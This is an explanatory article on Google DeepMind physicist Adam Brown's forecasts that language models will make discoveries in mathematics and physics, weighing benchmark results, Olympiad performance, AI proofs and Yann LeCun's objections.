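# Adam Brown on when and how AI will make scientific discoveries

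## Adam Brown, his public statements and how he tracks the models

Adam Brown is a theoretical physicist who leads Blueshift, a research team at Google DeepMind that works on AI's scientific and reasoning abilities. He is also a core contributor to Gemini, Google's family of language models. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions and solve problems. Since December 2024, Brown has argued in interviews, lectures and one public debate that these models will make discoveries in mathematics and physics, work he used to do himself.

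Brown studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, took a doctorate at Columbia and then held posts in the physics departments at Princeton and Stanford, according to his Aspen Center for Physics biography, *Adam Brown*. At Stanford he taught general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. His research covered the Big Bang, black holes, quantum computation and odder subjects such as space elevators. He joined Google in 2018. By his own count he has written about forty physics papers, but he has stopped. According to 机器之心's *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026), a Chinese press report on one of his lectures, he now regards writing papers one at a time as an indulgence when he could be helping to build a machine that produces knowledge in bulk.

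Brown is building the systems he makes forecasts about. Google sells them, and a strong result for Gemini reflects well on his own team. That doesn't make his numbers wrong, and he works more closely with the models than most people who argue about them. But some of his most striking figures come from tests that nobody outside Google has seen, and those figures deserve less weight than ones other people can check.

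### The public statements

Brown has set out his views mostly in speech, on these occasions:

- 26 December 2024, the date in Metacast's *Adam Brown* (2024): his first interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It runs to nearly four hours, mostly on cosmology, with a little over twenty minutes on AI. Here he guessed, with a "perhaps", that a model able to invent general relativity was ten years off.
- 29 April 2025: a physics colloquium at Stanford, which Stanford University's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics* advertised.
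- 16 November 2025: a debate in Brooklyn with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that language models lead to human-like intelligence. The host announced it in Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies* and released the video in December.
- 14 January 2026: a public lecture in Aspen, Colorado, which the local station broadcast as Aspen Public Radio's *Training Sand to Think* (2026).
- June 2026: a colloquium at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Canada, and a recorded lecture there that may or may not be the same event.
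- July 2026: a second Dwarkesh interview, which is mainly a lesson on general relativity and black holes and turns to AI at the end.

Brown has kept the colloquium's title but changed its abstract. In the April 2025 version, the models had gone from preschooler "to undergraduate and beyond". By June 2026 he had changed "undergraduate" to "graduate student".

It is unclear whether the Perimeter colloquium and the recorded lecture are the same event. The institute's archive dates *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics* (Brown, 2026) to 3 June. Perimeter's video is called *Training Sand to Think*, like the Aspen talk, and has a more informal abstract. SciVideos' *Talks by Adam Brown*, a catalogue of recorded physics talks, lists only one AI talk by him, which suggests a single event under two names. The two abstracts, however, suggest that he gave one talk to physicists and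 another to the public, perhaps on the same visit. A single event seems slightly more likely.

### How a language model learns

In the Perimeter lecture, Brown compares making a model to growing something rather than writing a program. Both 机器之心 and Video Highlight's *Training Sand to Think*, a machine-made summary, give his account. Engineers begin with a network of artificial neurons whose connections have random strengths. They feed it text and make it guess the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. A good guess strengthens the connections that produced it and a bad guess weakens them. After a million words the output is still gibberish. Somewhere between tens of millions and billions of words, it becomes grammatical but stiff. After tens of trillions, roughly the whole internet, the model can hold a conversation about almost anything. This stage, called pre-training, is followed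 by post-training, which teaches the model to be polite and to do what the user asks instead of only continuing the text. The biggest models now have a few trillion adjustable connections, against about a hundred trillion in a human brain. No one writes in a rule for solving an equation. If a model can solve one, it learned to do so in training, which leaves open whether it learned a method or just the answer.

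### What general relativity says

Brown treats the rediscovery of general relativity as the hardest test for an AI scientist. Explaining the theory to the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, in July 2026, he named two facts that Einstein started from. The first is that light has a finite speed, protected by a symmetry. The laws of physics take the same form for all observers in steady motion, so they all measure the same speed of light. Einstein built special relativity on this in 1905, and it follows that nothing can travel faster than light. Newton's law of gravity conflicts with this because, in his formula, jiggling the Sun would change its pull on the Earth at once, when the change ought to take eight minutes. The second fact is that an object's resistance to being pushed (its inertial mass, the m in F = ma) equals the measure of how hard gravity pulls on it (its gravitational mass, the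 m in F = GMm/r²). This looks like a coincidence, since an object's electric charge has no such tie to its mass. Experiments have now confirmed the equality to about one part in 10¹⁵. Because the two masses are equal, m cancels, leaving a = GM/r², and a feather and a brick fall side by side in a vacuum.

Einstein's clue was that one familiar class of forces is always proportional to inertial mass, as gravity is. When you swing a bucket of water over your head, a "centrifugal force" seems to pin the water to the bottom. That force is only the water's tendency to keep going straight, so it is proportional to the water's inertial mass. In 1907 Einstein asked whether gravity might be the same sort of thing. If so, a piece of chalk in free fall is moving in a straight line and a person sitting in a chair is not, which makes sense if spacetime is curved. Brown compares this to the flight from San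 Francisco to London, which looks bent on the seat-back map although it is the straightest route over a round Earth. Einstein did not finish the theory until 1915. It accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit and predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition confirmed in 1919.

### The private exam

Brown tracks the models' progress with a final exam that he set years ago for his graduate course on general relativity at Stanford. He never published it, so models cannot have seen the questions online. In *Adam Brown*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that models scored zero three years before the interview and did about as well as a weak student one year before it. By December 2024, they had been getting nearly everything right, but only for a couple of months, and he was retiring the test. He also acknowledged that the exam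 may be easy for a graduate course.

Brown told the story slightly differently in his Perimeter lecture. According to both accounts of the lecture, the models reached full marks within eighteen months, and 机器之心 adds that the exams covered quantum mechanics as well as general relativity. The two versions may well be compatible, since eighteen months could be the time from a poor mark to a perfect one, or the time for a different set of exams. Brown has released neither the questions nor the marks, so others cannot repeat the test, and his account is an expert's testimony about a trend.

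### MATH and GPQA

The public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, are easier to check. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, marked by a computer that compares the model's final answer with the known one. Brown says that the best model at the time scored 6%, a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist 90%. These figures match the original results, in which large language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. But he is a bit hard on the early models. According to 机器之心, he said 6% was hardly better than guessing, because the models could not understand the questions. Blind guessing would score close to zero, since the answers are free-form rather than multiple choice. The models also scored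 up to 15% on the easiest problems, and their worked steps stayed on topic even when they were wrong.

Brown claims that his team's system reached 90% on MATH in the middle of 2024. When the benchmark was new, forecasters had thought 50% by 2025 was optimistic. The team celebrated with a roller disco. Google's published scores make the claim plausible. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, gave a score of 53.2% in December 2023. A year later, *HARP* (2024), a paper presenting a harder test, listed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 86.5%, a figure reported by the model's developers. Progress was uneven. A system called Minerva passed 50% almost at once, according to 机器之心's account of the lecture, but the first Gemini models scored only slightly higher at the end of 2023. Google's models made most of the remaining gains in the months that followed. Brown says that within six months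 of the party, ordinary released models were solving nearly all of MATH, which made it useless as a test.

GPQA came next, a set of science questions at about the level of a first-year doctoral exam. Brown puts experts' scores at around 70% in their own subject, and a physicist would struggle with the chemistry. Models began near random guessing, passed the experts during 2024 and 2025, and now get almost everything right. As a result, new tests now take longer to write. Brown told Patel in 2024 that a few years earlier his team could find any number of high school problems online that models failed. By 2024 it was hiring people with doctorates, who might produce one great problem a day.

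### Learning or memory

A model trained on most of the internet may well have been trained on the test questions too. To rule this out, Brown's team wrote new questions of the same kind that had never been online. Scores hardly fell, according to both accounts of the lecture, though neither gives a number. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two other precautions Google has taken: filters that remove test questions from the training data, by meaning as well as by matching phrases, and an unpublished test called HiddenMath.

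*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), also from Gemini's developers, reports a more detailed check with mixed results. Human experts marked the models' proofs for 30 hard problems, 18 of them newly written. Grok 4 Heavy, a rival model from xAI, scored 76.2% on six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but only 11.1% on the new ones. The Gemini version that Google had prepared for the International Olympiad scored 69.0% and 61.1%. The new problems may be harder, and six is a small sample, so memorization may not explain all of Grok's drop. Even so, the contrast suggests that Brown's result on look-alike questions holds for some models and not others, and that a high score on a public test is weak evidence of ability until someone tests the same model on new questions.

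Brown gives an example of a model answering from memory. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because he is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Brown changed the riddle so that the mother dies and the text states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but the model still answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother. This is a harder test than the look-alikes his team wrote, because the wording stays familiar while the right answer changes.

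### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids much of this problem because its six questions are new each year. In the debate with LeCun, Brown pointed to Olympiad problems that were not in the training data, The Decoder reported. He also recalls a Turing Award winner telling him, little more than a year before the Perimeter lecture, that language models would never solve such problems.

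Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced the result for Google DeepMind on 21 July 2025, and it matches Brown's description. The model solved five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours. IT-Online noted that the Olympiad's coordinators marked them by the criteria they use for students. About 8% of contestants win gold. The year before, Google's systems scored 28 points, a silver medal, and needed the problems in a specialised formal language. OpenAI's model also scored 35 in 2025, and Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Google's announcement, pointed out that both models failed on problem 6.

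This is the best supported of Brown's measurements, because the questions were new and outsiders graded whole proofs instead of final answers. As with the others, though, somebody already knew the solutions. The setters had picked problems that a talented teenager can solve in an afternoon with existing tools, and they could recognise a correct answer. A researcher has to choose a problem without knowing whether it can be solved, and in physics, as Brown concedes, there is no good way to verify a new theory quickly. He seems well aware of the difference between these tests and research. In the 2024 interview where he reported near-perfect marks on his general relativity exam, he also said he had not seen a model do anything like inventing the theory, "or even a toy version of that".

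## Why he expects language models to make discoveries, and when

In the same interview, Brown explained why he still expects models to make discoveries. He first granted the sceptics' point that they are in some sense "just interpolators". Interpolation here means solving a new problem by combining things already known. A student interpolates when she notices that an unfamiliar physics question resembles one she has seen, and uses the resemblance to turn it into mathematics she can solve. Brown told Patel that any science problem takes some "creativity or interpolation", as though the two were much the same.

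In Brown's view, the level of abstraction at which models interpolate "keeps going up and up and up". Finishing a sentence in the manner of other sentences is interpolation at a low level. Finding a bug in a program is at a higher level, because presumably nobody has made exactly that mistake before. Brown's own example is at a higher level still. He asked a model about squeezed light, a quantum form of light that gravitational-wave detectors use, and it explained why his understanding of it was wrong.

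Brown then argues that even the step from Newton's physics to general relativity is presumably "just interpolation at some sufficiently grandiose level of abstraction". This is a claim about people as much as about machines. Newton had already noticed that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and centrifugal force was familiar too, so in 1907 Einstein was combining known ideas. If that was interpolation, a model that keeps reaching higher levels of abstraction should be able to do it one day.

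### What the argument predicts

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this view. Once we know how someone made a discovery, we can nearly always describe it as a combination of earlier ideas at some level of abstraction, so no discovery by a model could show that it was doing more than interpolating. And if models went decades without finding a new theory, Brown could reply that they hadn't yet reached a high enough level of abstraction. Calling general relativity interpolation therefore can't support a forecast, but it does answer the common objection that models can't discover anything because they only recombine what they have read. Anyone who makes that objection has to explain which human discoveries were more than recombination.

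Brown's forecast depends on the claim that the level of abstraction keeps rising. Someone could test that by ranking problems by abstraction before models attempted them, but Brown offers no such ranking. He relies instead on exams, which are ordered by how hard people find them, and a model that does very well on a doctoral exam can still fail a reworded riddle.

In the interview, Patel asked why models, which have knowledge of almost every field, weren't constantly making discoveries simpler than relativity. A reasonably clever person with that knowledge might notice that magnesium affects something in the brain, that the same thing is associated with headaches, and that magnesium might therefore help. The question is awkward for Brown because joining two published facts is about the lowest level of interpolation. He agreed that a human who had read and remembered as much would probably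 be stronger. He compared the models to chess programs, which examine far more positions than a person of the same playing strength, perhaps because they are worse at evaluating them. If so, a higher level of abstraction won't be enough by itself, because a model also has to pick out which of a million possible combinations are worth examining further.

By July 2026 Brown had a more concrete account of how a machine might find general relativity. He told Patel that the theory needs very little experimental evidence beyond the two facts Einstein started from, and that the options from there are limited. You could tell one copy of a model to take the equality of inertial and gravitational mass very seriously, tell another to give up the idea that two events can be simultaneous for everyone, and so "explore the entire tree". This account can be tested, at least in principle, on a model trained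 only on text from before Einstein.

It also makes the job sound shorter than the eight years Einstein needed to get from his idea to the finished theory. As Brown tells it, Einstein predicted along the way that the Sun would bend starlight by only the Newtonian amount. Expeditions to Argentina and Crimea would have caught the mistake, but clouds stopped the first and the outbreak of war stopped the second. An automated search that gave up on a line of thought after one wrong prediction would have given up on Einstein's.

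### Why he expects the climb to continue

In his Perimeter lecture, Brown gave a reason to think the models will keep improving. In 2020, several researchers with backgrounds in physics found a scaling law. As 机器之心 reports it, when they increased a model's size, training text and computing power in proportion, its skill at predicting the next word improved along a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The line has since held over eight orders of magnitude. Computing power for the leading models has grown about fourfold a year and spending about 2.7-fold. Brown gives even more credit to researchers who keep finding and removing waste in the training process.

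He sees plenty of room for spending to grow, because a top training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the US economy produces nearly thirty trillion a year. But if spending grows 2.7-fold a year, a $300 million run would cost 1% of US output in about seven years, and all of it less than five years after that. Spending can't grow at this pace much beyond the early 2030s, so any later progress would have to come from cheaper chips and better methods. The scaling law also describes only how well a model predicts text, so nobody can use it to predict the point at which a model will invent a theory.

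### "Perhaps in 10 years"

In December 2024, Brown told Patel that language models would be able to invent general relativity from the physics of the turn of the last century "perhaps in 10 years", though he said the timing was "not totally clear". He "kind of" agreed with a view he had heard, that this may be "the very last thing" models learn to do. He described the theory as in some sense humanity's greatest leap, and said that once models can make it, they will have "fully encompassed human intelligence".

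Ten years from that interview is the end of 2034. Brown didn't say how he arrived at the number, and he gave no new one when he returned to the subject in July 2026. The date is for the last great discovery, so on his view lesser ones come sooner. An AI proof in 2026 therefore doesn't settle whether he is right about 2034.

At the debate with LeCun in November 2025, Brown also said that AI systems could become conscious around 2036 if progress continues at its current pace, The Decoder reported. This guess is separate from his predictions about discovery, because a model might well invent a theory without having any experiences.

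Brown's later remarks give some reason to doubt that general relativity will come last. If it takes only two facts and a limited set of options, a machine might reach it before many smaller results in fields where researchers repeatedly need new experiments. Brown ranks discoveries by the size of the leap a human had to make, but the order for a machine may depend more on how much it can do without a laboratory.

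### The chess analogy

Brown's fullest account of how the change might unfold is a comparison with chess. In the Perimeter lecture he showed a graph of computers' playing strength rising steadily over the years, measured in Elo, the rating system for chess players. According to 机器之心, he divides this history into four periods. At first chess computers were toys, and a sensible move was a surprise. Then they became tools, good for endgames or for remembering openings. Next came the "centaur" period, when a grandmaster working with a computer could beat anyone or anything else. Now a top player with a computer does best by letting it choose every move.

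He thinks science can follow almost the same course. Chess computers were better at tactics and search than people of the same overall strength, but worse at strategy. He sees the same pattern in today's models, which apply known lemmas and techniques well but are worse at judging where research should go, though he thinks they are catching up fast. Chess programs also needed far more games than any human plays in a lifetime, but they played so fast that training took less time. They kept improving after they passed the best humans, since there was no reason for them to stop at our level. The best human players are now stronger than ever, partly because they learn from the machines, and the game has never been more popular.

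Brown concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Mathematics and physics are more complex than chess and offer far more possibilities, according to Video Highlight. A bigger difference, at least for physics, is that a chess game ends with a winner, so a program can finish a game and then use the result to correct its evaluation of every move. A checked proof can provide a similar signal in mathematics, but a new theory of gravity comes with none. The analogy is therefore much more reliable for mathematics than for physics, though even for mathematics it gives only the order of events and not their dates.

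### If progress stalls, and if it doesn't

In one of the two futures Brown described in the lecture, the models stop improving today. He thinks physics would still change, according to 机器之心. That is plausible, given how physicists were already using the models in 2024. He told Patel that asking a model to quantise gravity was useless, but that it could find relevant papers better than any other kind of search and was a patient tutor on advanced topics that have no good textbook.

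In the other future, progress continues. Fully independent AI scientists arrive, then an AI Einstein, and he says he can't predict what happens after that. There would soon be many AI Einsteins, because a trained model can be copied and the price of any fixed level of ability has been falling fast. According to Video Highlight, he speaks of billions of superhuman AIs working on physics.

It is easy to believe that a model could be copied a billion times, but less clear how much the copies would add, since they would share the same blind spots. Brown remarked in July 2026 that Einstein's method of sitting and thinking did not work so well for Einstein later in life. If one Einstein can spend decades on the wrong track, a billion may do the same unless something makes them try different approaches. Brown proposes assigning the copies different starting assumptions, which he thinks would help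 more in some sciences than in others.

He expects the next few years to be a centaur period, in which human experts and AI tools settle many old questions together. His team had already worked this way with professional mathematicians in 2025.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun also has a stake. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models and has raised over a billion dollars. When the debate's moderator asked whether language models understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to TeamDay's unsigned summary, *Do LLMs Understand?*

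LeCun's main objection is that the way language models predict text doesn't carry over well to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, but there is no finite list of possible next frames in a video. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives the example of a camera panning across a room. The model can't predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average. Researchers have tried cutting images into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun says this doesn't work well.

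LeCun connects this to science in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika. He argues that scientists find representations that leave out what they can't predict. The gas law PV = nRT gives the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. The backward motion of some planets looked baffling until astronomers put the Sun in the middle, which made it obvious that the Earth was overtaking them. LeCun wants machines to learn such representations from raw data and make their predictions in those representations. He calls his design for this JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture).

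He also wants a "world model", which predicts what happens next from the present state of things and an imagined action. A machine with a world model could plan or simulate an experiment. He says that language models need training for every kind of situation, and that there is always a question nobody prepared them for, which makes a system that seemed brilliant look stupid. Brown's surgeon riddle is a good example.

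A four-year-old has learned how objects fall and that they still exist when out of sight, much of it in a few months. A language model is trained on text that would take a person half a million years to read. Yet at the time of the debate, LeCun said, no robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can learn to do in minutes.

The published figures for this comparison are inconsistent. The Decoder reports that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that a child has therefore taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of four, roughly as much as the largest language models. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, which at that rate makes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about ten times the reported total. TeamDay gives the rate as 2 megabytes a second, which makes 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The larger rate probably comes from older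 talks. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed 2 million nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, or 20 megabytes a second in total, and correctly got 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four, against 2 × 10¹³ for a language model of the time. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a reader's check of his sums, cites an estimate that supports 2 megabytes a second and adds that the real information content is probably much lower.

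In the 2024 comparison, the child took in over fifty times as many bytes as the model. With the corrected, lower rate and today's larger training sets, the two take in about the same number, but the child learns from far fewer words and in far less time. Her bytes also come from a world where she can push and drop things.

LeCun also argued that progress in language models was saturating, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, another summary of the debate. He had watched earlier generations of researchers promise human-level machines and fail. Of his arguments, the claim about saturation has held up worst, at least in mathematics, where AI systems proved major results in 2026. In April 2026 he still dismissed the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses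 a new approach to AI* (2026). But he has no doubt that some kind of machine will eventually match humans in every field, including science.

### Brown's replies, and what matters for theory

Brown thinks the models' slow learning matters less than how capable they eventually become. He pointed out that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, yet nobody concludes that the cat is cleverer. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played far more games than any grandmaster and then beat everyone. TeamDay reports that LeCun drew the opposite lesson from AlphaZero, that a learner who needs so many games is missing something that people have.

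LeCun has a point when it comes to theoretical physics. A chess program can keep generating fresh data by playing itself, but nobody can produce new experimental results inside a data centre. A new theory also begins with no papers about it, and Brown told Patel in 2024 that models were typically weak on topics with only a handful.

Brown's other two replies concern whether the models reason at all. The first is that they have succeeded on new Olympiad problems. The second is that researchers can freeze and replay a model's artificial neurons, which no one can do with a brain. When they do this with a mathematics problem, Brown says, they find circuits that carry out the calculation, and the model built those circuits while learning to predict the next token. This is good evidence that a model can learn a method as well as an answer. It is weaker evidence that a model can make discoveries,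 because a circuit for a known kind of calculation may not help it invent a new kind.

Much of LeCun's case applies only to machines that have to see and move. Theorists work with words and equations, which are already discrete symbols, so a system doing theory doesn't have to predict pixels. Nor does it need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. LeCun told Manyika that a computer can run programs and check mathematical proofs, which lets a system rate its own work. He objects that a pure language model doesn't search, but he accepts that some newer systems do, by generating many candidates and using a second network to pick the best. Brown's plan to explore a tree of options would be this kind of search.

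The argument about representations does apply to theory, and Brown partly agrees with it. He told Patel that breakthroughs in physics have often come from a new way of writing a problem down. Physicists joke that Einstein's greatest contribution was a notation for sums. Brown hopes that better models will invent new representations. LeCun doubts that training on text will enable them to, because text contains only the abstractions people have already made. General relativity is a hard case for both of them. Einstein had to change what counts as a straight line, which is the kind of move LeCun describes, but he did it with very little data and a lot of thought, which is how Brown imagines a language model doing it.

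Physicists are having a similar argument. In *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, Chua (2026) reported for Physics World on a session at the American Physical Society's March meeting in Denver. Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years and that physics could have 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. He measured a model's intelligence by its number of adjustable connections, and said that number was growing about tenfold a year. That doesn't fit the figures in Brown's lecture, where models went from about a billion connections to a few trillion in ten years, or a little more than doubling annually. Matthew Ginsberg, who works at Google DeepMind, as Brown does, but was giving his own opinion, argued against Schwartz. He said that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that only people can do it so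 far, and that models give the consensus answer when a physicist's best work goes against it. Within months an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians believed, which counts against his claim about consensus, though people had chosen the question. Despite their disagreement, Schwartz and Ginsberg both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

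## What he says the models still lack

In December 2024, Brown said that he hadn't seen a model produce anything like a new theory, and that physicists would have no good way to check the theory quickly if one did. In June 2026, he added that models had little agency and learned slowly. AI systems have since improved a lot in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much less in work where somebody has to judge whether an idea is any good.

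### Original ideas

The models Brown described in 2024 mostly worked at undergraduate level and did best on subjects that many people had written about. He estimated that there were at least a thousand papers on squeezed light, the subject on which a model had corrected him.

He also said that to solve a physics problem, a model first has to turn a question in words into a mathematical one, and then solve that. The mathematics needed for the first step already exists in an exam, but in research somebody may have to invent it. A good notation can be part of the invention, as Einstein's notation for sums was. Two lists of three numbers would normally be combined as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. Einstein wrote aᵢbᵢ and let the repeated letter mean "add up all the terms". The formula looks the same in four dimensions or ten, so a physicist can work in a space that she can't picture. Brown doubts that language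 models have any more natural feel for higher dimensions than people do.

Roger Penrose's notation for spacetimes had a similar effect. In the 1970s a new way of thinking about renormalisation, the procedure for removing infinities from calculations, helped physicists understand theories they had been using for years. Brown compares a good representation to a new experimental technique in a more applied science. He adds that a representation a model finds may suit the machine but be no use to us. It might even be hard to notice, because it could be a pattern among artificial neurons instead of symbols on a page.

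In November 2026 OpenAI's AI settled how fast two n × n grids of numbers can be multiplied, a question on which the existing literature offered little help. The school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and computer scientists have wondered ever since how low the exponent can go. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was exactly 2. The AI proved that it is 9/4. This required proving that no faster method exists, and Aaronson had not expected any such proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the problem of whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

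A model can now find a proof that experts had thought far out of reach, of an answer that many of them didn't expect. That is well beyond what Brown had seen in 2024. It still differs from Einstein's achievement, because the question about the exponent had been precise for more than fifty years, whereas Einstein had to come up with the question of whether a falling object moves in a straight line himself.

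### Working alone for a long time

In 2024 Brown described the models as assistants rather than agents. Video Highlight's machine-written summary of his June 2026 lecture lists "low agency and slow learning rates" among the limitations he named, and adds that both had improved. The summary gives no more detail, and its wording may not be his.

Five months later, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a result that is hard to reconcile with low agency. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed a computer check in the proof language Lean. The company then set the system to work on related problems, and in the process the system improved the original result twice.

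The conjecture is about how often a computer must look at its input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. They turned this into a problem about polynomials, which PSI compares to a dial wired to a row of on-off switches. The switches are the bits of the input, and the dial shows the quantum computer's chance of saying yes, from 0 to 1. They conjectured that if the reading varies much, at least one switch must have a noticeable effect on it, however many switches there are. If so, an ordinary computer can read that switch, find the next influential one, and so on until the remaining switches hardly matter. It needs more looks than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

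Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much credit belongs to PSI's harness, the software that runs the model. People chose the conjecture to work on, and if the harness did the planning, the agency may also lie partly in what PSI's engineers built. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's large release of proofs in October didn't include one for the conjecture, and he assumes the company had tried it. This is only weak evidence that the harness mattered, because OpenAI was using different models.

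The proof is weaker evidence about slow learning, because it builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others that may well have been in the model's training data. Slow learning would do more harm in a subject with only a few papers, where Brown had already found models weak.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tracked the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can mark, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement.

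### Why physics has no good verifier

In the 2024 interview, Patel proposed automating Einstein by running a thousand copies of a model, giving each a few observations to think about for a year or so, and keeping the most productive line of thought. Brown thought this might work, but he asked how the computer would know it was "onto a winner" if one copy came up with special relativity. Running many copies helps most when a right answer is easy to recognise. For example, you can check whether a new sorting algorithm, a procedure for putting a list in order, is faster by running it and timing it. But in physics, professors at prestigious universities disagree about which directions are worth exploring, and experiments can take a very long time to settle the argument.

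Aaronson's position shows how much a verifier helps. He doesn't yet understand the proof of his own conjecture, but he believes it because it passed Lean's check and other experts have gone through it. If a physicist received a new theory of gravity from a machine, she could use Lean to check that its conclusions followed from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions were true of nature.

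The lack of a verifier also makes a model harder to train. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones, so something has to identify which answers are right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

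Patel suggested testing new theories against the huge amount of data that telescopes have already collected. Brown objected that the theory that best fits the data isn't always the best theory, and cited the move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy. In the old system, each planet moved on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travelled round a bigger one. Astronomers could correct errors by adjusting the circles or adding more. Copernicus put the Sun in the middle but kept the epicycles, since nobody yet knew that orbits are ellipses. His system fitted the observations no better than the old one, so a computer choosing theories only by fit would have had no reason to switch.

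Brown said that physicists adopt some new theories because they are more beautiful, that beauty has been "a reliable guide in the history of science", and that "we'd have to teach these LLMs beauty". "Reliable" seems too strong, because earlier generations found perfect circles beautiful, but planetary orbits turned out to be ellipses. Brown also mentioned that physicists had hoped the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetry or extra dimensions, ideas that owed some of their appeal to elegance, and it found neither.

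Part of what he means by beauty might be easy to give a machine. Every extra circle adds a size, a speed and a starting position to adjust, and statisticians penalise models for having more adjustable numbers. But this penalty might not have favoured Copernicus's system, because it used epicycles too. It would have favoured Kepler's ellipses, more than sixty years later. Somebody had to back the Sun-centred system before it was clearly simpler, and an AI model would need taste to make that kind of choice.

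### How well models judge research

In his June 2026 lecture, Brown said that models were weaker on taste but catching up fast. In its newest tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers didn't consider a single one useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that METR now rates some newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. That improvement fits Brown's view.

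These results apply only partly to physics. Physicists also have to judge ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out, and a model that can't do this for AI research may well struggle with a programme in quantum gravity. But a physical theory has to meet some strict conditions, such as agreeing with Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low. A model can therefore rule out many bad theories by calculation alone, though it would need taste to choose the problem and to choose among the theories that remain.

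Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. In their own project, CRUX, AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

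There is good evidence for a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests for several years, and METR's one comparison over time shows improvement. All these tests concern AI research or philosophy, so they are indirect evidence about physics.

### Theory without experiment

In July 2026 Brown said that many models could explore the whole tree of options for general relativity. His idea was that a machine needs less taste when only a few theories are possible, because it can try them all. He told Patel that sciences differ in their "branching fractions" and in how much experiment it takes to rule out a branch.

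Einstein's problem shows how reasoning can rule out some theories without new experiments. Newton's law of gravity conflicted with the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Einstein could have let gravity break the rule, but he had spent years getting rid of such exceptions. He could also have copied what worked for electricity. The force between two charges follows the same kind of law as Newton's, and Maxwell's equations reconcile it with the speed limit by adding magnetism. But applying the same mathematics to gravity would make masses repel each other, as like charges do, so no new experiment is needed to reject that theory. Treating gravity like centrifugal force was a more radical option, and it led to general relativity.

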